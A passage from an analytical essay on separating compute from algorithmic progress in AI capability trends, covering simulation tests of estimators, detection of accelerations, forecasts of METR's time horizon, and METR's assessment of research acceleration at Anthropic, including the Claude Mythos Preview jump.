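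| +0.5 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 2.7x | Almost none |

In every row, compute and algorithms together add 0.57 points a year, so you can't tell from the trend in scores which row is right. The errors in the estimated efficiency gain are lopsided, as in Whitfill's formula. A correlation of +0.5 cuts the estimate by about half, while −0.5 multiplies it by four.

The last column shows why coverage is worth recording as well as average error. At a correlation of 0.1, k is off by only 0.01, but the interval contains the truth in 83% of samples instead of 95%. More data makes coverage worse, because the interval narrows around the wrong value. With 400 models, it is half as wide and contains the truth in only 48% of samples.

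The assumed spread in b is probably too small. Mertens and colleagues found a 41-fold gap in unexplained efficiency among large developers' models, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.25 in b if the logarithms of the efficiencies follow a bell curve. But compute also varies more than assumed here. With that larger spread in b and a standard deviation of 2 for ln F, as in the earlier pooled-line example, a correlation of 0.5 would shift k by about 0.06, nearly the same as in the table.

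A similar error can arise even if developers' choices of compute have nothing to do with their algorithms. Suppose evaluators test only the better half of each year's models. A small model is then tested only if its algorithms are unusually good, while a large one can qualify with mediocre algorithms. As a result, compute and b are negatively correlated among the tested models, even though they are unrelated among all models. With the same numbers as before and normal distributions, the estimated k falls from 0.17 to 0.12, and the estimated efficiency gain rises from 5.8x to about 27x. An analyst who fits k only to frontier models would make a larger error of the same kind.

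Estimating k within model families largely avoids this problem. But the method's second step tracks b over time among frontier models, so its result still depends on which developers are at the frontier. If the leaders of 2023 got there mainly through compute and those of 2025 mainly through better algorithms, b will rise faster at the frontier than among developers in general. That rise is real, so the analyst is wrong only if they treat it as the progress of the whole field.

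### Simulating an acceleration

Ho and colleagues simulated benchmark scores to see whether their stitching method could detect a sudden acceleration in AI progress. They had in mind a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and speed it up. The simulated models have capabilities and release dates but no training compute, so the results can't show how well the method recovers k.

In the paper's example, 600 models appear between 2020 and 2030. Model capability rises in a straight line until the start of 2027 and then twice as fast. The difficulty of 30 benchmarks rises at the original rate throughout. Each model's capability differs from the trend by random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. Ho and colleagues score each model on a random quarter of the benchmarks and keep only scores between 5% and 95%, since scores at the extremes carry little information.

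The estimator gets the benchmark scores without the underlying capabilities. It estimates those capabilities from the scores, picks out the frontier models, and fits two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint, whose date it also estimates. If the ratio of the second slope to the first exceeds a set threshold, it reports an acceleration.

With noise at the baseline level, the method detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two to three months if all models sped up. Noise had the largest effect on detection time, and raising it from half the baseline to four times the baseline made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter of them did. Surprisingly, the method took about as long to detect an eightfold speed-up as a twofold one. Perhaps the fit needs a few new frontier models after the acceleration begins,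 however high they score.

Ho and colleagues also simulated histories with no acceleration. The method falsely detected one in 38% of cases on average, and in between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the period covered. They therefore recommend using it alongside other evidence to flag possible accelerations for further study.

That limit on its use is sensible because, even if the method never missed a real acceleration, an alarm would be only 2.6 times as likely when there is one as when there isn't. If the chance of an acceleration was 10% beforehand, an alarm would raise it to only 23%.

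False alarms occur because the method can put the break wherever it fits best. Suppose it puts the break a month before the newest frontier model, and that model scores 0.05 above the trend, which is one standard deviation of the noise. The new slope is then 0.6 a year higher than the historical rate of 0.55, so progress seems to have more than doubled because of one model. Requiring a longer period after the break would prevent many such alarms, but it would also delay the detection of real accelerations. The figure of two to three months is therefore meaningful only together with the 38%.

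The paper's main text and appendix describe somewhat different settings. For example, the smaller share of models that accelerate is 25% in one and 10% in the other. The published code is therefore a better starting point for anyone who wants to repeat the test.

### The break of April 2024

When Ho and colleagues ran the same method on real benchmark data, they estimated a break in April 2024. Frontier capability rose by 0.352 points a year before the break and by 0.689 after it, which is 1.95 times as fast. This is just short of the twofold threshold they had set, so it did not count as a detected acceleration. Including the sparse data from before 2023 moved the break to mid-2024 and reduced the ratio to about 1.7.

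Later versions of the index give a similar result. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a 90% acceleration in April 2024. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports a rise from roughly 8 to 15 index points a year, but warns that scores from before 2023, which partly determine the slope before the break, are very uncertain.

METR's time horizon also began growing faster in 2024, but analysts disagree about when and by how much. Epoch AI dates the change to October and estimates a 40% acceleration. Ho and colleagues cite METR's finding that the doubling time may have fallen from seven months to four, an acceleration of 75%. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* places the start of the faster trend in February or March, months before the first reasoning models.

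To learn how far an estimated breakpoint can be from the true one, an analyst could simulate histories in which progress speeds up in September 2024 and record the dates that the method returns. If it often returned April, an April estimate would not be evidence against reasoning models as the cause. Ho and colleagues measured how long the method took to detect a break, not how accurately it dated the break.

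Chance alone seems unlikely to explain the 2024 break, despite the high rate of false alarms. Epoch AI's 2026 comparison of trend shapes found a speed-up on three of its four measures, and the speed-up remained under four ways of choosing which models to include. One of these ways prevents more frequent releases from looking like faster progress.

An error that affects several measures in the same way is harder to dismiss. Lewis argues that a change in the tests could have produced the apparent acceleration. Benchmarks released since 2024 are about 1.5 times as good as older ones at separating models of similar ability. Many of them test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which suit reasoning models. If new tests focus on what new models do best, those models will seem further ahead than they would on a balanced set.

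METR's measure could have the same problem. It combines a set of very short tasks with a set of longer ones, and the trend bends upwards at about the point where models have mastered the short ones. Lewis thinks the longer tasks separate models more sharply, because a model has to get many steps right in a row to finish one. A steady improvement in the underlying skill would then look like an acceleration. WeirdML V2, the one measure without a speed-up, is a single benchmark that separates models less sharply. Lewis considers his explanation consistent with the data but far from proven.

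One could test this explanation with a simulation in which true progress never changes pace. Each model would have two skills, general knowledge and reasoning, and newer benchmarks would put more weight on reasoning. The analyst would count how often the method reported a break in 2024 anyway. Defining steady progress would take some judgement, because one skill could grow faster than the other.

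The simulation should also include benchmarks that separate models more sharply. These could bias the stitching model even though it estimates a separate slope for each benchmark, because the fit includes a penalty on large values that holds down the steepest slopes. When Lewis removed the penalty, the newer benchmarks came out about twice as sharp as the older ones instead of 1.5 times. If the fit underestimates a benchmark's slope, it will overestimate the capability gaps between models. But the penalty also pulls the capability scores together, which shrinks those gaps, so the net effect is hard to predict without running the simulation.

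The index has changed since the 2025 tests. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 report on updating its method to a Bayesian model, which should give better-justified uncertainty ranges. Ho and colleagues tested a least-squares fit without such ranges, so their detection times and false-alarm rates may not apply to the current index.

### What a passed test leaves open

No published test seems to start with a known k and try to recover it through the whole process, from benchmark scores and incomplete compute figures to an estimated slope. Whitfill's simulation starts with losses and has one input. The simulation by Ho and colleagues includes the stitching step but does not model compute. No one appears to have combined the two simulations, although each takes little computing power to run.

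A combined test could settle some open questions about the estimates from model families. In Epoch AI's table, for instance, the weaker families have steeper slopes than the stronger ones, possibly because the index stretches the low end of its scale. An analyst could check this by simulating families that all have a k of 0.17, giving them the same patchy set of tests as the real ones, and fitting the index. If the weaker simulated families still had steeper slopes, the difference in the real table would be at least partly an artefact. If all the estimates were about 0.17, other explanations would become more likely.

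A perfect score on such a test would show only that the estimator copes with the faults the test's designer thought to include. Ho and colleagues gave each simulated model a single capability, as their estimator assumes. Real models have uneven skills, so the true rate of false alarms may well be higher than 38%.

Their simulation also simplifies the noise by drawing it from a bell curve. The real deviations were compatible with a bell curve in one statistical test but not in three others. Ho and colleagues don't consider this critical because they are mainly interested in frontier models. But it may matter more for the frontier than for the average, because the frontier consists of record scores. If extreme scores are more common than a bell curve implies, records will jump more often by chance.

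A failed test is easier to interpret than a passed one. If an estimator can't recover the known answer in a simple simulation that satisfies all of its assumptions, there is little reason to trust it on real data.

It is tempting to go a step further and adjust a simulation until its output matches the real record, then read off the k that produced the match. This doesn't work, because different histories can lead to the same output. Ho and colleagues' regression of real scores on log compute and date implies a k of about 0.12 and an efficiency gain of 20x a year. Three invented histories come close to this:

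| Invented history | Estimated k | Efficiency gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| True k of 0.17, developers with better algorithms use less compute (correlation −0.5) | 0.12 | 24x |
| True k of 0.17, evaluators test only the better half of models | 0.12 | 27x |
| True k of 0.12, b rises by 0.37 a year, no faults | 0.12 | 22x |

The true gain is 5.8x in the first two histories. The Llama families' average slope of 0.168 fits those two slightly better than the third, but the slope of Llama 3.1 alone is 0.12. Errors in the compute figures could produce a similar result again.

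To tell such histories apart, analysts need data in which algorithmic quality doesn't influence compute. Whitfill suggests experiments that assign compute or algorithms at random. For example, a laboratory with several promising recipes could choose at random which to train at a larger scale, instead of picking the one that did best in small trials. He also suggests looking for an instrument, something that changes one variable without directly affecting the other. A delayed chip delivery might be one if the shortage didn't lead the developer to work harder on its algorithms. That condition is hard to verify, and DeepSeek's experience suggests that it sometimes fails.

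Experiments are also limited, because only small runs are cheap enough to repeat. If some algorithmic improvements depend on scale, the slope in small runs may differ from the slope at the frontier. A simulation that includes such improvements has no single true k either, so its author has to state the compute range over which the estimator should recover the slope.

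## Using the estimate to forecast and to explain accelerations

With a value for k, a forecaster can turn an expected path of compute into an expected path of capability. They can also work backwards from a past acceleration in capability to estimate how much extra compute could have produced it. Both uses depend on an assumption about where algorithmic progress comes from, and that assumption often matters more than the exact value of k.

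### If compute growth slows

Suppose compute growth falls from 5x a year to 2.2x, which halves the yearly rise in ln F. With k at 0.168, compute then adds 0.135 points a year to the capability score instead of 0.27. If algorithmic progress doesn't depend on compute, b still rises by 0.297 a year, and total growth falls from 0.57 to 0.43 points a year. If algorithmic progress does depend on compute, the growth of b halves too, and total growth falls to 0.28. A gain as large as the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5 takes 1.9 years at the original rate, 2.4 years if only compute's contribution slows, and 3.7 years if algorithmic progress slows too.

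Whitfill and colleagues built their forecast of METR's time horizon on the assumption that algorithms depend on compute. Write H for the time horizon, X for the compute that a laboratory spends on experiments, and A for the factor by which better algorithms multiply training compute. Their model has two equations:

H = f(A × F)

yearly change in A ∝ A^(1−β) × X^λ

The first makes the time horizon depend only on effective compute. The second comes from the economics of research. In it, λ sets how much experiments help, and β sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find as algorithms improve. Dividing the second equation by A gives a growth rate proportional to X^λ / A^β. That rate can only hold steady if A^β grows as fast as X^λ, so in the long run

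yearly growth of ln A = (λ/β) × yearly growth of ln X

Whitfill and colleagues think A gets close to this path within months, because compute is growing so quickly. If training compute and experimental compute both grow at rate g, the logarithm of the time horizon H grows at γ(1 + λ/β)g, where γ is the slope of ln H on ln F. Halving g therefore halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

This holds only if γ is constant. Whitfill and colleagues infer that it was constant between 2019 and 2025 because compute and the time horizon both grew steadily, and they use the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families as a check. For Qwen, they estimated time horizons from benchmark scores. For Llama, they ran METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does. With their correction for the uneven use of data, a single slope for both families is 0.454, so ten times the compute multiplies the time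 horizon by 2.8. Ho and colleagues' mapping from capability scores to time horizons converts this to a k of 0.12, the same as their slope for Llama 3.1. This agreement is expected because Llama 3.1 is one of the two families.

The slope also gives a rate of algorithmic progress:

yearly growth of ln A = (yearly growth of ln H) / γ − yearly growth of ln F

For the non-Chinese models with both a time horizon and a compute estimate, the result is 1.265, or an efficiency gain of about 3.5x a year. The 95% interval runs from 0.667 to 3.614, or 1.9x to 37x a year. Unlike the 2024 estimate from language-model losses, this one includes gains from post-training. The central figure is sensitive to γ. If compute in the sample grew fivefold a year, raising γ from 0.454 to 0.62, the value implied by a k of 0.168, would reduce the estimated gain from 3.5x to 1.6x.

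The forecast multiplies future compute growth by the past ratio of time-horizon growth to compute growth, so it doesn't need a separate estimate of γ. Whitfill and colleagues estimated that ratio for OpenAI alone. They reconstructed its research spending from tax filings and Epoch AI's data, then converted dollars to FLOP with some guesswork about chips, prices and utilisation. For future compute, they used OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, as reported in *The Information*, and assumed that growth then continues at its 2029–2030 rate. On this path, compute stays near its trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly.

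An AI system that completes month-long tasks with 50% reliability then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. One with 80% reliability arrives 7 years later than the simple trend implies. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period. If the growth rate halves two years from now, a milestone that was four years away is delayed by two years, and one that was eight years away by six.

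The delays also depend on whether returns to compute diminish. When Whitfill and colleagues let γ fall as compute grows, the fit to the two model families improved slightly (R² rose from 0.949 to 0.972), and the delay to week-long tasks at 50% reliability went from 2 years to 7. This large increase depends on slight curvature in the data from only two families.

### Does research need compute or people?

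Whitfill and colleagues call their compute-only assumption contestable. It rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve algorithms fast enough to keep accelerating progress without more chips. The historical record can't show whether the assumption is true, because the time horizon and compute would have followed the same straight lines if algorithms had advanced at a steady rate for reasons unrelated to compute. The time horizon also seems to have grown faster from 2024 on, so the lines may not both be straight.

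An appendix to the forecast adds research labour, L. With estimates for OpenAI that put the weight on labour at 0.67 and λ/β at 0.95, the growth of the time horizon is proportional to

1.31 × yearly growth of ln(compute) + 0.64 × yearly growth of ln L

OpenAI's staff grew about 1.6x a year. If compute grows fivefold, compute contributes 2.11 and labour 0.30, for a sum of 2.41. Halving compute growth lowers the sum to 1.36. This 44% drop is close to the 45% that Whitfill and colleagues report, and only slightly smaller than the 50% drop when labour is left out. They add that a company short of money for chips would probably hire more slowly too.

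Labour makes so little difference here because hiring is slow. If AI systems count as researchers, L could grow much faster. If it grew tenfold a year, the extra labour would make up for the compute slowdown. The sum would be 1.06 + 1.47, or 2.53, slightly more than the 2.41 from before the slowdown. With the same growth in L and no slowdown, it would be 3.58. The equation probably exaggerates the effect of labour, because it lets labour replace experiments without limit. Even so, a forecaster has to find out how much AI systems already add to research.

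### From effective compute to human ability

Forecasts of automated research are often expressed in tenfold increases of effective compute, a unit that is hard to interpret by itself. In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Ryan Greenblatt tries to convert it into human ability. He estimates that each tenfold increase adds about 1.2 standard deviations of ability within a profession and also allows three times as many copies of the AI system, each running 1.25 times as fast. One standard deviation above the median is the 84th percentile, and two is the 98th. He warns that 1.2 sounds too precise and that he means "maybe a bit above 1 SD with huge error bars".

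He got the figure mainly by comparing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 on exams that people also take. He converted each model's percentile into standard deviations and subtracted:

| Exam | GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| SAT reading and mathematics | 0.5 |
| GRE quantitative | 1.0 |
| LSAT | 1.2 |
| GRE verbal | 1.4 |
| AP calculus | 1.9 |

The average is 1.2 standard deviations. Greenblatt estimates that the two models differ by 10x to 30x in effective compute, so a tenfold increase corresponds to roughly 0.8 to 1.2 standard deviations. He found a similar figure for OpenAI's reasoning models. On the AIME and the programming competition Codeforces, o1 beat o1-preview by about one standard deviation, and o3 beat o1 by about the same amount. OpenAI said that o3 used ten times the compute of o1, and Greenblatt thinks the increase from o1-preview to o1 was about as large.

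Comparing successive models is less precise than fitting a slope within one model family. The Llama 2 models share a recipe and have compute figures in FLOP, whereas OpenAI changed its algorithms and data between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Greenblatt therefore had to guess the gap in effective compute, partly from the price per token, and any algorithmic improvement he didn't account for adds error to that guess. For the reasoning models, the tenfold steps are in reinforcement learning compute, which at the time was a small part of total training compute.

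Other comparisons give much higher figures. The relation between brain size and IQ suggests 2 to 6 standard deviations per tenfold increase, and the training curve of AlphaGo Zero suggests 2 to 4. Greenblatt gives the brain comparison little weight. He also expects a constant gain in standard deviations to overstate progress near the top of the human range.

The conversion also depends on an unstated value of k. Greenblatt's median guess is that effective compute would rise by six orders of magnitude, or a factor of a million, in the first year after AI systems fully automate research at a company. At 1.2 standard deviations per order of magnitude, that is a gain of 7.2 standard deviations. He equates the millionfold increase with about five years of ordinary progress, at 15x a year. If frontier scores rise by 0.55 a year, 15x a year corresponds to a k of 0.20. With k at 0.12, an ordinary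 year is worth 98x, and a factor of a million is only three years of progress. Someone who takes the compute increase from one source and the standard deviations from another can easily combine two different values of k without noticing.

### Anthropic's doubled rate of progress

Anthropic gave METR's staff access to internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, as its main measure. Since October 2025, the AECI scores of Anthropic's models have risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would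 not be surprised if the multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3.

The estimate depends on which models go into it. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across METR's alternative analyses and falls to 1.4 with models from all developers included. METR says that lower figure may arise because the index understated Anthropic's earlier scores or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes models that Anthropic has not released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). All of these ratios also depend on the assumption that a point on the index represents the same amount of capability at every level, which Lewis disputes.

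METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Outsiders can use k to check how plausible this is. On the scale of Ho and colleagues, doubling the growth of frontier scores means going from 0.55 points a year to 1.1. If b keeps rising by 0.297 a year, growth in compute has to account for the other 0.80 points. Dividing 0.80 by k, which is 0.168, gives about 4.8, so compute would have to grow by a factor of e^4.8, or about 120, every year. The table repeats the calculation for other rates of acceleration and for the steepest and flattest Llama slopes, each with its own growth of b.

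| Growth of scores relative to the past | k = 0.20 | k = 0.168 | k = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1x | 6x a year | 6x a year | 6x a year |
| 1.4x | 13x | 17x | 22x |
| 1.9x | 51x | 86x | 220x |
| 2x | 67x | 120x | 340x |

These figures are rough because they apply industry-wide estimates to one company. Still, METR's conclusion holds without a precise slope as long as the acceleration is large, because no developer could increase its training compute 50-fold every year for long. If the acceleration were only 1.1x, the bottom of METR's range, compute growth of 6x a year would be enough to explain it, hardly faster than the historical 5x.

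Ruling out faster compute growth leaves two explanations that fit the scores equally well. With compute still growing fivefold a year, scores rise by 1.1 a year if k stays at 0.168 and b rises by 0.83 a year, or if b keeps its old pace and k rises to 0.50. The slope k could rise because an algorithm works better at scale, or because compute moves from pretraining to reinforcement learning while the total grows as before.

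The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If compute growth then halved, scores would rise by 0.97 a year with the faster b, but by only 0.70 with the steeper k. Anthropic could find out which is right by training a small and a large model with its October 2025 recipe and another pair with its October 2026 recipe. A faster b would give the new recipe the same lead at both sizes, while a steeper k would give it a bigger lead at the large size.

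### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

The equation C = k ln F + b has no term for who did the research, so METR relied on interviews, surveys and internal records to connect the acceleration to AI assistance. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but calls this substantially uncertain. It thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Staff told METR that AI systems mostly speed up research as assistants and seldom make important contributions on their own.

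The survey evidence is weak. The Indian Express reports that in informal Slack polls, employees who used Anthropic's best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR gives these answers little weight because people put little effort into them and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt had already found it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were as valuable as having every employee work four times as fast.

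In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) objects to the 80% on different grounds. Training compute is only part of a laboratory's compute, and experiments use a lot of the rest. If AI makes researchers faster, a company has good reason to buy more compute to test their ideas. Tadepalli uses a model by Greenblatt in which the rate of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45. After accounting for the growth in R&D compute, he concludes that less than half of the acceleration is due to AI.

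For b to rise by 0.83 a year instead of 0.297, software progress has to be 2.8 times as fast. That takes 6.5 times as much research labour if R&D compute stays on its old path, but only 2.8 times as much labour and compute if the two rise together. Tadepalli argues from Anthropic's incentives, so confirming his argument requires data on the company's actual spending on experiments. If he is right, limits on R&D compute would slow research more than METR's 80% suggests, and the assumption by Whitfill and colleagues that algorithms depend on compute would be more plausible than it first appears.

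The pseudonymous commenter nostalgebraist offers a simpler explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), pointing out that the acceleration of the industry's frontier in 2024 came from OpenAI's models, and that Anthropic's showed none until late 2025. Each company sped up once, by a factor of about two, so Anthropic's acceleration might be the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, a year later. This fits METR's view that causes other than AI mattered in late 2025, and it would be one way for k to rise without faster growth in total compute. However, the data on both companies are sparse. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's scores should keep rising at the new rate, whereas AI assistance should make them accelerate further as the assistants improve.

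METR says it may be overestimating the acceleration if it has given too little weight to causes other than AI, the index's focus on tasks with checkable answers, or the possibility that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. It may also be underestimating the acceleration, because some growth rates have risen further recently and the index has at times understated real-world effects. METR saw no bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress within 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, so it isn't confident in that conclusion either.

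Readers can't check most of this, because Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative from METR's report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and said it wanted to withhold information that could accelerate other developers. An outsider would need some of the missing data, such as compute by type of training and past gains in algorithmic efficiency, to separate b from k. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, and promises the company's own analysis "in the coming weeks". Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which includes figures on how the company divides its compute, was published earlier and is not the promised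 analysis.

### Claude Mythos Preview: one large run or a new trend?

In spring 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview two months after releasing Claude Opus 4.6, and the new model's index score was far above the trend. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* converted the jump into 2.86 doublings of the time horizon, which would raise it from about 12 hours to 87. If that pace were a trend, the time horizon would double every three weeks.

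Todd cautioned in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that this was a single data point and that an unusually large increase in training compute, which Anthropic couldn't sustain, might explain it. Eight months of progress in two months is six months more than the trend predicts, or 0.275 points at 0.55 points a year. With k at 0.168, a training run with five times the expected compute would produce about that much by itself, which supports his caution.

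A jump like this can easily look like a faster trend. Suppose a developer's scores rise by 0.55 a year and jump by an extra 0.275 halfway through the year, because all its models from then on use five times more compute than expected. A straight line fitted to evenly spaced models from that year has a slope of 0.96, which is 1.75 times the true rate, even though progress before and after the jump is no faster than it used to be. Mythos Preview came out about halfway through the year that METR studied.

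The next evidence favoured a jump. In the LessWrong discussion of *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a commenter quoted Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7, a later model, was back on the pre-Mythos trend. If Mythos had greatly accelerated Anthropic's research, one might expect Opus 4.7 to be above that trend. But the commenter also noted that Anthropic might have distilled Opus 4.7 from the larger Mythos model, in which case the trend may have continued only because of Mythos.

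In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi concedes that the public models alone are consistent with a one-time jump at Mythos and no change in the rate of progress, but argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out. METR's finding about training compute also counts against the idea that one oversized run explains the whole year's progress.

A mixture of the two remains possible. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) replots METR's chart and finds that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fits the points well. Even that slope would require compute to grow about 35-fold a year if nothing else had changed. But the slope estimate rests on very few models. Two of the unreleased models have the same dates as public ones, and dprkay suspects that they are versions of the same pretrained models as those public ones. If so, they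 add little independent evidence about how fast Anthropic has improved since Mythos.
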